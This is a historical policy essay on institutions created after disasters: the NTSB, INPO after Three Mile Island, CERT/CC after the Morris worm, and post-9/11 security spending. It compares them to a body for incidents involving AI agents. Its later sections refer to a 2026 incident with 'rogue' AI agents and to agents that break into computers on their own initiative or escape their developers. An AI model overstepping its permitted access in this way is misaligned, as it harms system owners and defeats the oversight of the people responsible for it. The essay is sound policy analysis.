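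On 30 June 1956 two airliners that had left Los Angeles three minutes apart collided over the Grand Canyon. All 128 people on board died, the most in any airline accident up to then. Both planes were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots had to watch for other aircraft themselves. A controller in Salt Lake City had position reports that put both at 21,000 feet over the same stretch of desert at about the same time, but controllers had no duty to warn crews in uncontrolled airspace. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated accidents at the time, concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time. The fairly obvious remedy was to have controllers with radar keep airliners apart at high altitude.

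Officials were already planning a new system. A study group had reported on the overloaded airways at the end of 1955, and in February 1956 President Eisenhower asked Edward Curtis, a Kodak executive, to draw up a long-term plan. In 1957 Curtis recommended a single independent aviation agency, with a temporary board to develop equipment in the meantime. Congress created the board that summer but had not yet created the agency when military jets hit two more airliners, in April and May 1958, killing 61 people. The day after the second collision, Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create the agency, and Eisenhower signed it in August.

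The new Federal Aviation Agency, renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1967, took charge of air traffic control, safety rules, and the airspace that civilian and military planes shared. The armed services had the most to lose because they had controlled much of their own traffic, but the 1958 collisions probably made that control hard to defend. Airlines had good reason to want the agency, because they had ordered jets much faster than their propeller planes and needed passengers to trust the jets.

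Earlier collisions had not led to a new agency, even when a former fighter plane hit an airliner approaching Washington in November 1949 and 55 people died a few miles from Congress. By 1956 there was much more air traffic, and people inside the government were already working on a plan. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, but so few cases are only weak evidence for it.

Congress left accident investigation with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated fares and routes. When Congress created the Department of Transportation in 1966, it gave the work to a new body, the NTSB, which opened in April 1967. The change was part of a general reorganisation, and no single crash prompted it. The NTSB reached its own conclusions but relied on the department for money and administrative support. The department also contained the FAA, whose rules and controllers the NTSB often had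 to criticise.

A near miss in 1972 shows how little the NTSB could do if the FAA ignored its recommendations. The cargo door of a DC-10 blew open over Ontario, and the crew landed with no deaths. The NTSB recommended changes to the door within weeks. But the head of the FAA accepted an informal promise from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 blew open near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

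The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation. Congress reasoned that the board needed complete separation to be free to criticise any agency. The act gave the board no power over the FAA, but it required the secretary of transportation to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days, including any the department refused.

#### How the board investigates

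After a major crash, the NTSB sends a team within hours. An investigator in charge assigns groups of specialists to subjects such as the engines, the weather, air traffic control and the crew's performance. The board has only about 400 employees, so it depends on outsiders through what it calls the party system. The FAA has a right to take part. The board can also invite the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union if it needs their technical knowledge, but it does not admit lawyers or insurers.

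The manufacturer's engineers help collect and check the facts, and they learn early about faults that they may have to fix on other planes. They take no part in the board's analysis, although their company can submit its own view of the cause. The staff then draft a report, and the board's five members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations, often a year or more after the accident. No more than three members can belong to the same political party.

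The people who know a plane best often work for the company that may have to pay for its failure. A review that the board commissioned from the research organisation RAND in the late 1990s warned that this conflict of interest could compromise investigations. But an investigator who excluded the manufacturer would have to reconstruct its knowledge from documents, and would probably take longer to find a fault that other planes might share. People who propose an AI board on this model have to make the same trade-off.

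Federal law also tries to keep the board out of disputes over money. No part of the board's report can be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, a rule that dates from the 1930s. The board's regulations apply this rule to the report that contains its conclusions but let litigants use the investigators' factual reports. Board employees can testify about what they observed but can't give an opinion on the cause. Victims can still sue the manufacturer, but they need their own experts to explain why the plane crashed. A company that cooperates still risks handing over damaging facts, but plaintiffs can't show a jury the board's official conclusion about the cause.

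The board's recommendations are not binding, but by its own count recipients have adopted more than four in five of them. Airlines and manufacturers benefit when passengers believe the explanation for a crash, and few would gain if each crash led to a dispute between rival experts.

### Three Mile Island and the companies that policed each other

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators saw the water level rise in a tank connected to the reactor, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency pumps. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, so there was no serious damage.

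Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had designed the reactor, realised that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. Joseph Kelly wrote a memo about it in November 1977. In February 1978 Bert Dunn wrote a more forceful one, urging the company to warn its customers not to cut back the emergency pumps too early. Another department had questions about the advice, nobody resolved them, and the warning never reached the operators of other plants. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also raised concerns about Davis-Besse. He presented them to two commissioners in March 1979, a few days before the accident in Pennsylvania.

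On 28 March the same type of failure happened at Three Mile Island, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, this one running at almost full power. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency pumps, as operators at Davis-Besse had, and about half the core melted.

Very little radiation escaped. People living nearby received, on average, a smaller dose than that from a chest X-ray, and most later studies found no clear effect on cancer rates. The alarm was much greater than the measured physical harm. After days of contradictory official statements, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and roughly 140,000 people left the area. The owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months and faced a clean-up that cost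 about a billion dollars.

President Carter appointed a commission of 12 under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October and blamed people and organisations more than equipment. It found that the operators' training and instructions had not prepared them for what happened, and it described in detail how the company had failed to act on the Davis-Besse memos. It also recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners but strengthened the chairman's powers. Opponents of nuclear power wanted a halt to construction, but no version of that proposal won a majority on the commission.

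The commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Utilities had started planning a body to do this before the report appeared, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December 1979. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the Navy's first nuclear submarine, and the institute borrowed much of its approach from the Navy's strict reactor programme. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, typically spend about two weeks watching people work at a plant, then rate the plant. INPO also helped set up a system that screens fault reports from all plants and sends the important ones to the others. Such a system could have got Dunn's warning to Three Mile Island.

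INPO had no legal power over utilities. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why they obeyed it anyway. Executives believed that one more serious accident, at any plant, could end the whole industry, so each had a stake in how the worst-run plant operated. The heads of the utilities learned how each other's plants were rated at a private annual meeting, where a poor rating was embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer required its members to belong to INPO and considered the ratings when setting premiums. The NRC's power to close a plant reinforced these pressures.

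Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure needed the regulator's help. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left in early 1988.

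The institute has lasted more than 45 years without a statute of its own, but the utilities were unusually well placed to regulate themselves. There were only a few dozen, and most had a local monopoly, so they lost little by telling each other about their mistakes. Companies that compete for the same customers would find this harder. INPO also keeps its ratings from the public, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well it works. Its inspections did not prevent a dangerous lapse at Davis-Besse itself, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid.

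#### Did the response stall nuclear power?

Some critics argue that the government's response to Three Mile Island did more harm than the accident. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and ordered changes to control rooms, training, equipment and emergency plans. Utilities had to alter half-built plants, and the delays were expensive because the utilities had borrowed to pay for construction. If the United States burned more coal as a result, the extra air pollution would have killed far more people than the accident did.

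The main reply is that utilities had turned away from nuclear power before the 1979 accident, so the accident can't have caused that turn. Orders peaked in the early 1970s, and utilities later cancelled every reactor ordered from 1975 to 1978. Demand for electricity had grown much more slowly since the 1973 oil crisis, while interest rates and construction costs had risen.

So the accident did not end a boom in orders, but dozens of reactors were still under construction in 1979, and most of them took longer to finish and cost far more than earlier plants. The new rules were surely part of the reason, but so were high interest rates, and some utilities slowed construction because they no longer needed the power. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to say whether the NRC's response as a whole was an overreaction.

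The charge is much weaker against INPO, because its members also wanted their existing plants to run reliably. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. INPO can't take all the credit, since utilities also learned from experience and consolidated their plants under fewer owners. But a plant that breaks down less often earns more, so utilities had a reason to keep paying for the institute long after the public had stopped thinking about Three Mile Island.

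## The Morris worm and the founding of CERT/CC, 1988 to 2005

Like INPO, the computer emergency team CERT had no statute of its own. It began in 1988 with an informal agreement and a few part-time staff, after the Morris worm, which killed nobody and did no lasting damage.

### The worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. Morris seems to have intended a harmless experiment. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, and researchers used it mostly for e-mail, file sharing and access to distant supercomputers.

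The worm could get into a machine in four ways. The developer of sendmail, a widely used mail program, had left in a testing feature that let a stranger send commands instead of a message. Another program, fingerd, did not check the length of the requests it received, so the worm could send an overlong request that overwrote part of the program's memory and let the worm take control. The worm also guessed passwords. Many machines at the same site admitted each other's users without a password, so the worm could spread from one infected machine to the others.

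Morris did not want copies of the worm to pile up on one machine, so each new copy looked for an existing one, and one of the two would normally quit. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by faking the signal that a copy was already there. To get around this, Morris made one copy in seven skip the check and keep running, according to Make Tech Easier, a technology site. Busy machines therefore collected copies faster than they lost them, until some were too slow for anyone to log in.

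Nobody counted the machines the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, about a tenth of the internet. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and is now the Government Accountability Office, examined where that figure came from. Someone had reportedly taken an estimate that the worm infected 10 per cent of MIT's machines and applied it to the whole network, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the internet put the total between 1,000 and 3,000, and the cost between $100,000 and $10 million, a range too wide to be of much use. Later accounts have tended to give higher numbers of infections. Shackelford writes in *What the world's first cyber attack has taught us about cybersecurity* that the worm infected "tens of thousands" of systems.

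The worm deleted no files and leaked no private data, so most of the cost was staff time. The incident was also a near miss. Experts told GAO that with a few changes the worm could have erased files, or altered them for weeks without anyone noticing.

### A defence made of phone calls

The first reports from outside Cornell came at about nine that evening. Most of the people who stopped the worm were university programmers. Berkeley posted a fix for sendmail before dawn on Thursday and one for fingerd around midnight that night. By Friday evening most sites were clean. It helped that several experts on Berkeley Unix, the operating system the worm attacked, happened to be in town for a workshop.

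The programmers were using the network that the worm was clogging. A warning that someone at Harvard posted early on Thursday took 26 hours to reach MIT, a few miles away. Many sites disconnected their machines, which kept the worm out but also cut them off from the fixes. People telephoned each other instead. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes how people sometimes wondered whether a fix was really another virus, or whether the caller was really from MIT. They settled many of these doubts because they knew each other personally. Two of the MIT programmers, Jon Rochlis and Mark Eichin, concluded that "the 'old boy' network worked".

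It worked less well for people outside the network. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, had no Unix expert on site and received contradictory advice about the fixes. Its staff got the first fix hours after Berkeley posted it, and they could not tell who had written the fixes or whether they were safe.

On 8 November more than 75 researchers and officials met at the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), where Morris's father was chief scientist. They agreed unanimously on 11 recommendations, published in the Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). The first was to set up a coordination centre where site managers could report problems and get solutions at any hour. Others included a team of specialists on call, a bank of telephone lines for use if the network failed, and training for system operators. The proceedings credit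 the old boy network, not government staff, with defeating the worm, and warn that officials would need that group's trust.

The attendees also recalled a German hacker who had broken into American military computers in 1986. Some of the computers' operators refused to believe the investigators who told them about it. The intrusion was arguably more serious than the worm, because the hacker's associates sold what he found to the KGB, but it led to no new response team. He had worked quietly for months, and most of his victims did not know about each other. The worm fits Birkland's conditions for a focusing event much better because it was sudden, it hit one community, and everyone learned of it at about the same time.

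### How quickly DARPA founded CERT

DARPA had funded the network from which the internet grew, and knew many of the people who had fought the worm. On the day of the meeting, two of its scientists, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, sent the agency's director a memo, *Account of the 2 November 1988 internet virus* (1988). They proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team" to coordinate the response to emergencies, check rumours and promote prevention. They included rumours because a hoax about a coming virus had prompted much defensive work that May. Officials with the rank of general or admiral would give the team its authority, and elite programmers would serve on it for fixed terms.

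DARPA set up something more modest. On 14 November its deputy director for research, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. They agreed to start a response team at the institute, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015).

This meeting is the source of a popular but mistaken story that the government built a new institution in 12 days. After 12 days there was only an agreement between two men. DARPA announced the team on 6 December, almost five weeks after the worm, and the first call came in that night. The Foundation for American Innovation's think-tank essay *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) notes that later testimony shortened the 12 days to 72 hours.

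The manager, Richard Pethia, took until the end of that week to find four people who could work on it part-time. Slayton and Clarke found from interviews that some of the original staff had never worked in computer security. Mark Zajicek, who had a degree in electrical engineering and bioengineering, answered the phone, wrote down the problem and passed it to someone at the institute who understood it. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, decided she could do that too, and later became a leader in helping other teams get started. Ken van Wyk, who ran a mailing list on computer viruses, did not join until June 1989.

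The Pentagon regarded the Pittsburgh centre, known as the CERT Coordination Center or CERT/CC, as a prototype. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) called for a national centre under the NSA's security centre and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A recent law had given NIST responsibility for unclassified government computers and the NSA responsibility for classified ones, so a national centre needed both. DARPA could pay an institute it already sponsored, which is probably why the Pittsburgh centre came first, and the joint centre seems never to have opened.

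#### What GAO wanted instead

GAO examined the incident at the request of Edward Markey, a House subcommittee chairman, and reported in June 1989. It found three main weaknesses. Nobody was in charge when an emergency affected the whole internet. Many sites were careless about security, with weak passwords and administrators who did the job part-time alongside their own research. Software vendors were also slow to fix flaws. More than a month after the worm, several had reportedly still not supplied fixes for the two programs it had exploited.

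The vendors had reasons for the delay. One large company told GAO that a single repair could require about a dozen versions for different machines, that each version needed testing in case it opened a new hole, and that sending the repair to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. Publishing a repair quickly also showed intruders where the hole was. Berkeley released a fix for a file-transfer program in October 1988. Over the next two months, intruders used the same hole to enter computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which used software from another vendor that had not yet issued a fix, and at the Mitre Corporation, which had failed to install the fix on one machine.

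By then CERT/CC had a core of five people and more than 100 outside specialists on call. It had no authority over anyone, and its staff expected to depend on DARPA funding for another three to five years. GAO supported the team but did not think it was enough. GAO recommended that the president's science adviser set up a group of the agencies that funded the internet to make security policy for the whole network.

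The subcommittee held a hearing on the report that July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*. But the White House science office did not intend to follow the recommendation, and GAO eventually closed it as not implemented. The team that two men had agreed on in conversation survived, while the plans that relied on senior officers, two rival agencies or the White House failed.

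### More teams, in more countries

CERT/CC was chartered on the assumption that other networks would have their own teams, so it never planned to handle every emergency itself. In the summer of 1989 it held a workshop, with NIST's help, for people who might run such teams. Seventy-nine people registered, from companies such as IBM and AT&T as well as the armed services, intelligence agencies and police. The Department of Energy, NASA and the military soon had teams.

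A second worm showed why the teams needed to talk to each other. In October 1989 the WANK worm, short for "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", infected computers on a different kind of network. Experts at several sites analysed it separately, and small errors kept them from realising they were all studying the same worm. In 1990, 11 teams, nine of them from US government agencies, formed an association to share information. The association took the name Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992, partly because its earlier name, the CERT System, made it sound as if CERT/CC in Pittsburgh ran it.

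Response teams in other countries often started after an incident of their own. In 1991 two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers. CERT/CC helped the Danish research network and the police catch them, and the network then formed a team. In 1992 hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites. NASA subsidised Australia's connection to the internet, so the universities stood to lose money if the attacks continued. When their government refused to fund a response team, they started one anyway on a tiny budget. The team, which later became AusCERT, began work on 8 March 1993, according to its 2017 paper. Japan and South Korea modelled national centres on CERT/CC in 1996.

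CERT/CC's staff in Pittsburgh gave these teams a great deal of help, partly out of self-interest. Hackers all over the world were attacking American networks, and the staff needed somebody to call in each country. FIRST now has more than 800 member teams in over 110 countries, according to Make Tech Easier.

### Trust between strangers

Slayton and Clarke's history centres on how the growing number of response teams made it harder to know whom to trust with sensitive information. A response team has to tell other teams about unpatched vulnerabilities and about victims who want to stay anonymous. If the wrong person receives a warning, attackers can use it. In 1988 people had relied on knowing each other, which was no longer possible once FIRST had dozens of members.

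FIRST initially relied on sponsorship to admit new teams. An existing member had to nominate each team, and two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. Applicants also had to explain whom they served and how they kept messages secure. But the membership was changing quickly, and by September 1996 companies were the largest single group, with 23 of the 59 members. A task force that year worried that commercial teams would not share information, because they competed with each other and had promised their customers secrecy.

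Some of FIRST's leaders tried to replace personal connections with written standards. They worked through the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes the internet's technical rules, and published RFC 2350 in June 1998. It recommends that a response team tell the public whom it serves, who gave it authority, what kinds of incident it handles, and how to contact it securely. A stranger could then at least find the right team and know what to expect from it, though the document could not guarantee that the team would keep its promises.

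The Melissa virus tested the system in March 1999. It spread around the world faster than any earlier virus, and people called CERT/CC from countries including Sweden, Singapore and Qatar. Many teams just reposted CERT/CC's advice. FIRST asked its members what damage they had seen and took almost four days to assemble an answer. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, one of the organisers, recalled that "most of the global map was blank". That year, he and Moira West-Brown of CERT/CC argued that no single organisation could win the trust of every country.

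EuroCERT, a pilot centre for Europe's academic networks, opened in 1997 to pass messages between incident response teams and build a wider picture of attacks. Some teams found it too "top-down" and thought it duplicated their work, and the teams could not agree on what it should do. It closed in September 1999, when its funding was about to run out and its main operator left for a job at Cisco.

Its replacement, a service called Trusted Introducer, left the teams independent. From 2000 it listed European teams that it recognised as genuine and, for a fee, checked whether a team followed good practice. By 2006 it had listed 92 teams and accredited 48. Even Don Stikvoort, who ran it with Kossakowski, thought accreditation only made trust possible and that people still had to build it in person. European trainers found the same after they cut their course to two days to save employers money.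 Students asked for more time together, so the organisers added a social event on the Friday night.

Automation helped less than its designers had hoped. Several teams worked on a common electronic format for incident reports, but each group that joined wanted more features. The format became so flexible that two teams could use it only after agreeing in detail on how to fill it in, so they still had to know each other first. Encryption was more successful, and by 1998 FIRST required every applicant to supply a public key that others could use to check who had sent a message.

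Governments gradually took on part of the work. In 2003 the US Department of Homeland Security set up US-CERT, which worked with the Pittsburgh centre and also had to help protect civilian federal agencies. In 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within the department. CISA later absorbed US-CERT and retired its name, a kind of replacement that Peters and Hogwood found to be common.

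### Why CERT/CC lasted

CERT/CC passes the ten-year test, since it was more than ten years old when people around the world called it about the Melissa virus. It had several advantages at the start. It cost little, and its host institute already had a building, a contract and a sponsor. Users wanted the service because administrators could now call for help with a failing machine, even at midnight. CERT/CC could not give orders, so vendors and universities had little reason to oppose it, and Slayton and Clarke record no organised opposition to its founding.

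This explanation does not by itself account for EuroCERT, which was also cheap, had a host and could not coerce anyone, but closed after about two years. The clearest difference is that CERT/CC did a job nobody else was doing, whereas EuroCERT served teams that already did much of its job themselves. A body with no powers may avoid opposition, but it still needs people who depend on its work.

The worm's origin may also have helped CERT/CC become established. An American student had caused it by accident, so there was no foreign enemy and officials had less reason to hand the response to the military or intelligence agencies. But the Danish and Australian teams became established after deliberate attacks, so an accidental cause was not essential.

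Nobody had a detailed proposal for a body like CERT/CC ready in November 1988, which counts against the view that advocates must prepare years ahead. Scherlis and Squires wrote theirs in six days. DARPA could act on it because it had money and an institute under contract, and didn't need anyone's vote. For a small advisory body, a willing host may matter more than a finished plan. The drawback was that CERT/CC had a weak legal basis.

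### What it could not do

Nobody had to report attacks to CERT/CC, so it could not tell from its records how common they were. Congress did not pass a general reporting requirement for critical infrastructure until 2022, and it left CISA to write the details. CERT/CC was not an investigating board. The federal government first tried one for cyber incidents also in 2022, when it set up the Cyber Safety Review Board.

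CERT/CC also had no power over vendors. Buyers cannot easily tell secure software from insecure software, as Slayton and Clarke point out, so vendors have little reason to spend heavily on security. CERT/CC could warn a vendor privately and then publish the flaw. From 2000 it normally published after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a fix. Publishing was probably the strongest pressure it could apply.

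Worms kept spreading widely after CERT/CC was founded. In July 2001 Code Red infected more than 350,000 machines in less than a day, a month after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. In January 2003 Slammer reached most of the machines it could infect within about ten minutes, far too fast for people to organise a defence by telephone. These outbreaks show that coordination could not make up for bad software and administrators who did not install patches. CERT/CC may still have helped, but nobody knows how much worse the damage would have been without it.

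### The prosecution of Morris

The government also prosecuted Morris, but this had almost nothing to do with CERT/CC. In 1989 GAO doubted that a case would be easy, because no federal law dealt specifically with viruses. The closest one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, did not define "access", and jurors might struggle with the technical evidence.

Prosecutors used the 1986 act anyway, and Morris became the first person charged under it. A jury convicted him in January 1990, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,000 fine. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove that he meant to enter computers without permission, but not that he meant to cause damage.

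The case showed that an experiment could be a crime, but it did not repair software or help administrators reach each other. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, Mark Rasch, who prosecuted Morris, later said that the internet was as vulnerable as it had been in 1988. Some people at the time thought that the vendors who had shipped software with the security holes deserved more of the blame.

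The appeals court's rule would also be hard to apply to an AI agent that breaks into a computer on its own initiative. Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's machines, but if a developer gives an agent a different task and the agent breaks in to complete it, prosecutors may not find a person who intended the break-in.

### Does the comparison with AI agents hold?

After the July 2026 incident, Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, called it the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay develops the comparison, arguing that an accident whose causes people can work out is a chance to prepare for deliberate attacks, and that the government should build the capacity to respond instead of banning types of experiments. It also warns that the network around CERT took until about 2005 to mature, and that there will probably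 be less time with AI.

Much of this is persuasive. In both cases an experiment went further than intended, and the victims did not know what was happening or whom to ask. A team that answers the phone at any hour, knows the right person at each company and can confirm that a warning is genuine would be useful for incidents with AI agents. It would cost little, and an existing institute could host it. FIRST's experience suggests that the team's staff should meet their counterparts before an emergency, and that a standard reporting form will not replace those meetings.

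The comparison with AI agents is weaker when it comes to finding the cause of an incident and fixing it. In 1988 programmers at MIT and Berkeley captured copies of the worm and worked out its source code within days, without needing help from Morris or Cornell. Outsiders can't take apart an AI agent in the same way, because the developer usually holds the model and the logs. Closing the hole in sendmail took a few lines of code, but a developer may have to retrain a model to change how it behaves, and can't be sure that the change will hold in new situations.

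The people with the necessary skills in 1988 were also mostly academics with no product to protect, whereas today many work for a few rival companies. FIRST's history is somewhat reassuring, because the fear that commercial teams would not cooperate faded as people moved between universities, government and business. But many of the companies behind those teams sold help with other people's incidents. A frontier developer whose agent has escaped is more like the Unix vendors, who had to admit faults in their own products and were often slow to repair them. Participants at the meeting of 8 November 1988 had already noted that for many systems only the vendor had the skills to analyse an attack.

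Having a small number of companies makes a response team's job easier in some ways, because the team would need a short list of contacts rather than thousands of site managers. A developer can also shut down an agent that runs on its own computers, which nobody could do with the worm, though this does not help once someone has copied the model or the developer has released it publicly. Rivalry does not rule out cooperation either. In 2004, response teams from China, Japan and South Korea held a joint exercise during a period when nationalist hackers in China and South Korea were attacking Japanese sites.

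However, an exercise does not require anyone to hand over damaging evidence. An AI version of CERT/CC could pass on warnings and help victims with only the powers the original had. But to find out why an agent broke into a system, it would need the developer's consent or a legal right to access the logs and the model. CERT/CC never had such a right over vendors.

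## Fast laws after large shocks and the charge of overreaction, 2001 to 2010

Between 2001 and 2010, Congress responded to three shocks much larger than the Morris worm by creating bodies that could search passengers, discipline auditors or fine banks. Critics called each response excessive, though hardly anyone had said that about CERT/CC, the response to the worm.

### Testing a claim of overreaction

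The political scientist Moshe Maor, in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019), defines overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits. Maor counts perceived costs and benefits as well as objective ones, so whether a policy is an overreaction depends partly on how people see it. An airport search that does nothing to stop attacks still has a perceived benefit if it makes passengers feel safe. Maor also argues that politicians sometimes overreact on purpose, to pander to voters or to look well informed. If so, they would sometimes overreact even with better evidence about the risk.

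Cost-benefit analysis can test the objective part. It requires estimates of the harm that would happen without the measure, the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and the measure's cost. For rare disasters, the first estimate is mostly guesswork. Break-even analysis partly avoids this problem by starting from the cost and calculating how many disasters would have to happen without the measure for it to pay for itself. Readers can then judge whether that number is plausible.

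### Airport screening and homeland security

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines hired private contractors to screen passengers. Ten weeks after the attacks, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to replace the contractors with federal employees. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 14 months after the attacks. A commission under two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, had recommended a similar department early in 2001, so a proposal was ready. President Bush at first preferred a small White House office but changed his mind in June 2002. Congress fought mainly over whether the department's employees would keep their union protections. The department opened in 2003 with about 170,000 people from 22 agencies, including the TSA.

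A political scientist and an engineer, Mueller and Stewart (2011), tested the extra spending in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*. They estimated that by 2009 federal, state and local governments were spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than in 2001, and calculated the benefit like this:

benefit = (attacks per year without the security measures) × (loss per attack) × (share of the risk removed)

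For the last term, they assumed that the measures in place before 2001, together with a more alert public, removed 50 per cent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 per cent. They thought the second figure was a generous estimate. Passengers and crew had stopped the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009, and a street vendor had reported the car bomb in Times Square in 2010.

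If a small attack does $100 million of damage, the benefit equals the cost at $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or about 1,667 attacks a year.

In Mueller and Stewart's formula, the new spending stops 45 per cent of the 1,667 attacks, so the new measures would have to prevent 750 a year. (Dividing $75 billion by $100 million gives the same answer.) They overstate this number by describing all 1,667 as attacks the measures would have to prevent, but their conclusion still holds, since 750 a year is about two a day. The table applies the same arithmetic to the larger losses they considered.

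| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed without any of the measures | Attacks the new spending would have to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | A successful Times Square bomb (high estimate) | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 (upper limit) | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion | September 2001 | 5 every 6 years | 3 every 8 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion in Manhattan | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 67 years |

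The result depends heavily on the assumed size of the attack but very little on the assumed effectiveness of the spending. If the new spending had removed all of the remaining risk, the first figure would fall only from 1,667 to 1,500. The calculation also leaves out several costs that would have made the result worse, such as airport delays and an estimated 500 extra road deaths a year among people who drive to avoid the queues.

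The calculation covers the whole increase in spending, so it can't show that any particular measure was a waste. Mueller and Stewart say that some measures may well pass the test, and in other work they found that reinforced cockpit doors passed easily but armed air marshals did not. The calculation also does not show that the country would be better off without DHS, which also runs the Coast Guard and responds to hurricanes.

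#### Rare extreme attacks

One reply is that averages mislead when a few huge events cause most of the damage. The attacks of September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest terrorist attack on record. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) uses a global database to put the chance of at least one attack that large since 1968 at between 11 and 35 per cent. Such an attack was therefore unlikely but not extraordinarily so, and it would be a mistake to assume that another can't happen.

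But these figures are too low to justify the spending. Spread over about four decades, they imply a roughly 0.3 to 1 per cent chance a year of an attack of that size anywhere in the world. Mueller and Stewart's break-even rate for such attacks is about 83 per cent a year in the United States alone. The historical rate reflects the security in place at the time, so the rate without any security would be higher, but it would have to be at least 80 times higher to reach break-even.

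Nuclear terrorism is a harder case because there is no historical rate to use. In *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), Mueller and Stewart cite failed predictions, including one from 2007 by the physicist Richard Garwin, who put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year. That rate implies a 91 per cent chance of at least one explosion by 2018, but none happened. This is good evidence against Garwin's figure but weak evidence against the break-even rate of one in 30 years, at which 11 years without an explosion would still be more likely than not.

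Mueller and Stewart's better answer is that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should spend on preventing nuclear attacks. Guards at office buildings do little to stop an attack with a stolen warhead. The same applies to AI. An argument from catastrophe supports measures that would make that catastrophe less likely, but it does not justify every rule in the same bill.

#### Fear and the cost of the reaction

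The other reply is that fear itself does harm. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people frightened of a terrible outcome pay little attention to how unlikely it is, and that governments often respond with rules they can't justify. But he also noted that frightened people stop flying and avoid public places, and argued that a government should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks.

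The formula can count fear as part of the loss, but this makes little difference for small attacks. If the new spending stopped one small attack a year, the fear and damage from that attack would have to cost $75 billion for the spending to break even. Visible security may also remind people to be afraid.

For large attacks the argument is stronger, because the government's reaction can cost far more than the attack. Mueller and Stewart accept that if an attack set off a war as expensive as the one in Iraq, preventing one every few decades could justify the budget, but they say the sensible remedy is to restrain the reaction. That is good advice for a president, but an official who expects the next president to ignore it can reasonably include the cost of the war when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

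Defenders of the spending also argue that attacks were rare because security worked. Mueller and Stewart studied 124 Islamist plots against the United States between the 2001 attacks and the end of 2017. Terrorists carried out 27 of them, ten of which killed people, for an average of about six deaths a year. The authorities broke up the other 97, which were mostly the work of incompetent amateurs. Mueller and Stewart guess that without those arrests the toll might have been 12 to 18 deaths a year. Nobody can count the plots that security deterred people from starting. But a determined attacker who gave up on airports could still have chosen a shopping centre, and few did.

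On this evidence, the total increase in spending was probably an overreaction, but that judgment depends on how likely one thinks an unprecedented attack was.

#### Why the spending lasted

Doubts about their value did little to threaten either body, and both have easily passed the ten-year test. At Congress's request, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined how DHS analysed risk. In 2010 it reported that it found no methods good enough to support the department's decisions, except on natural disasters. When the Government Accountability Office asked for a cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, DHS replied that the study would be too burdensome.

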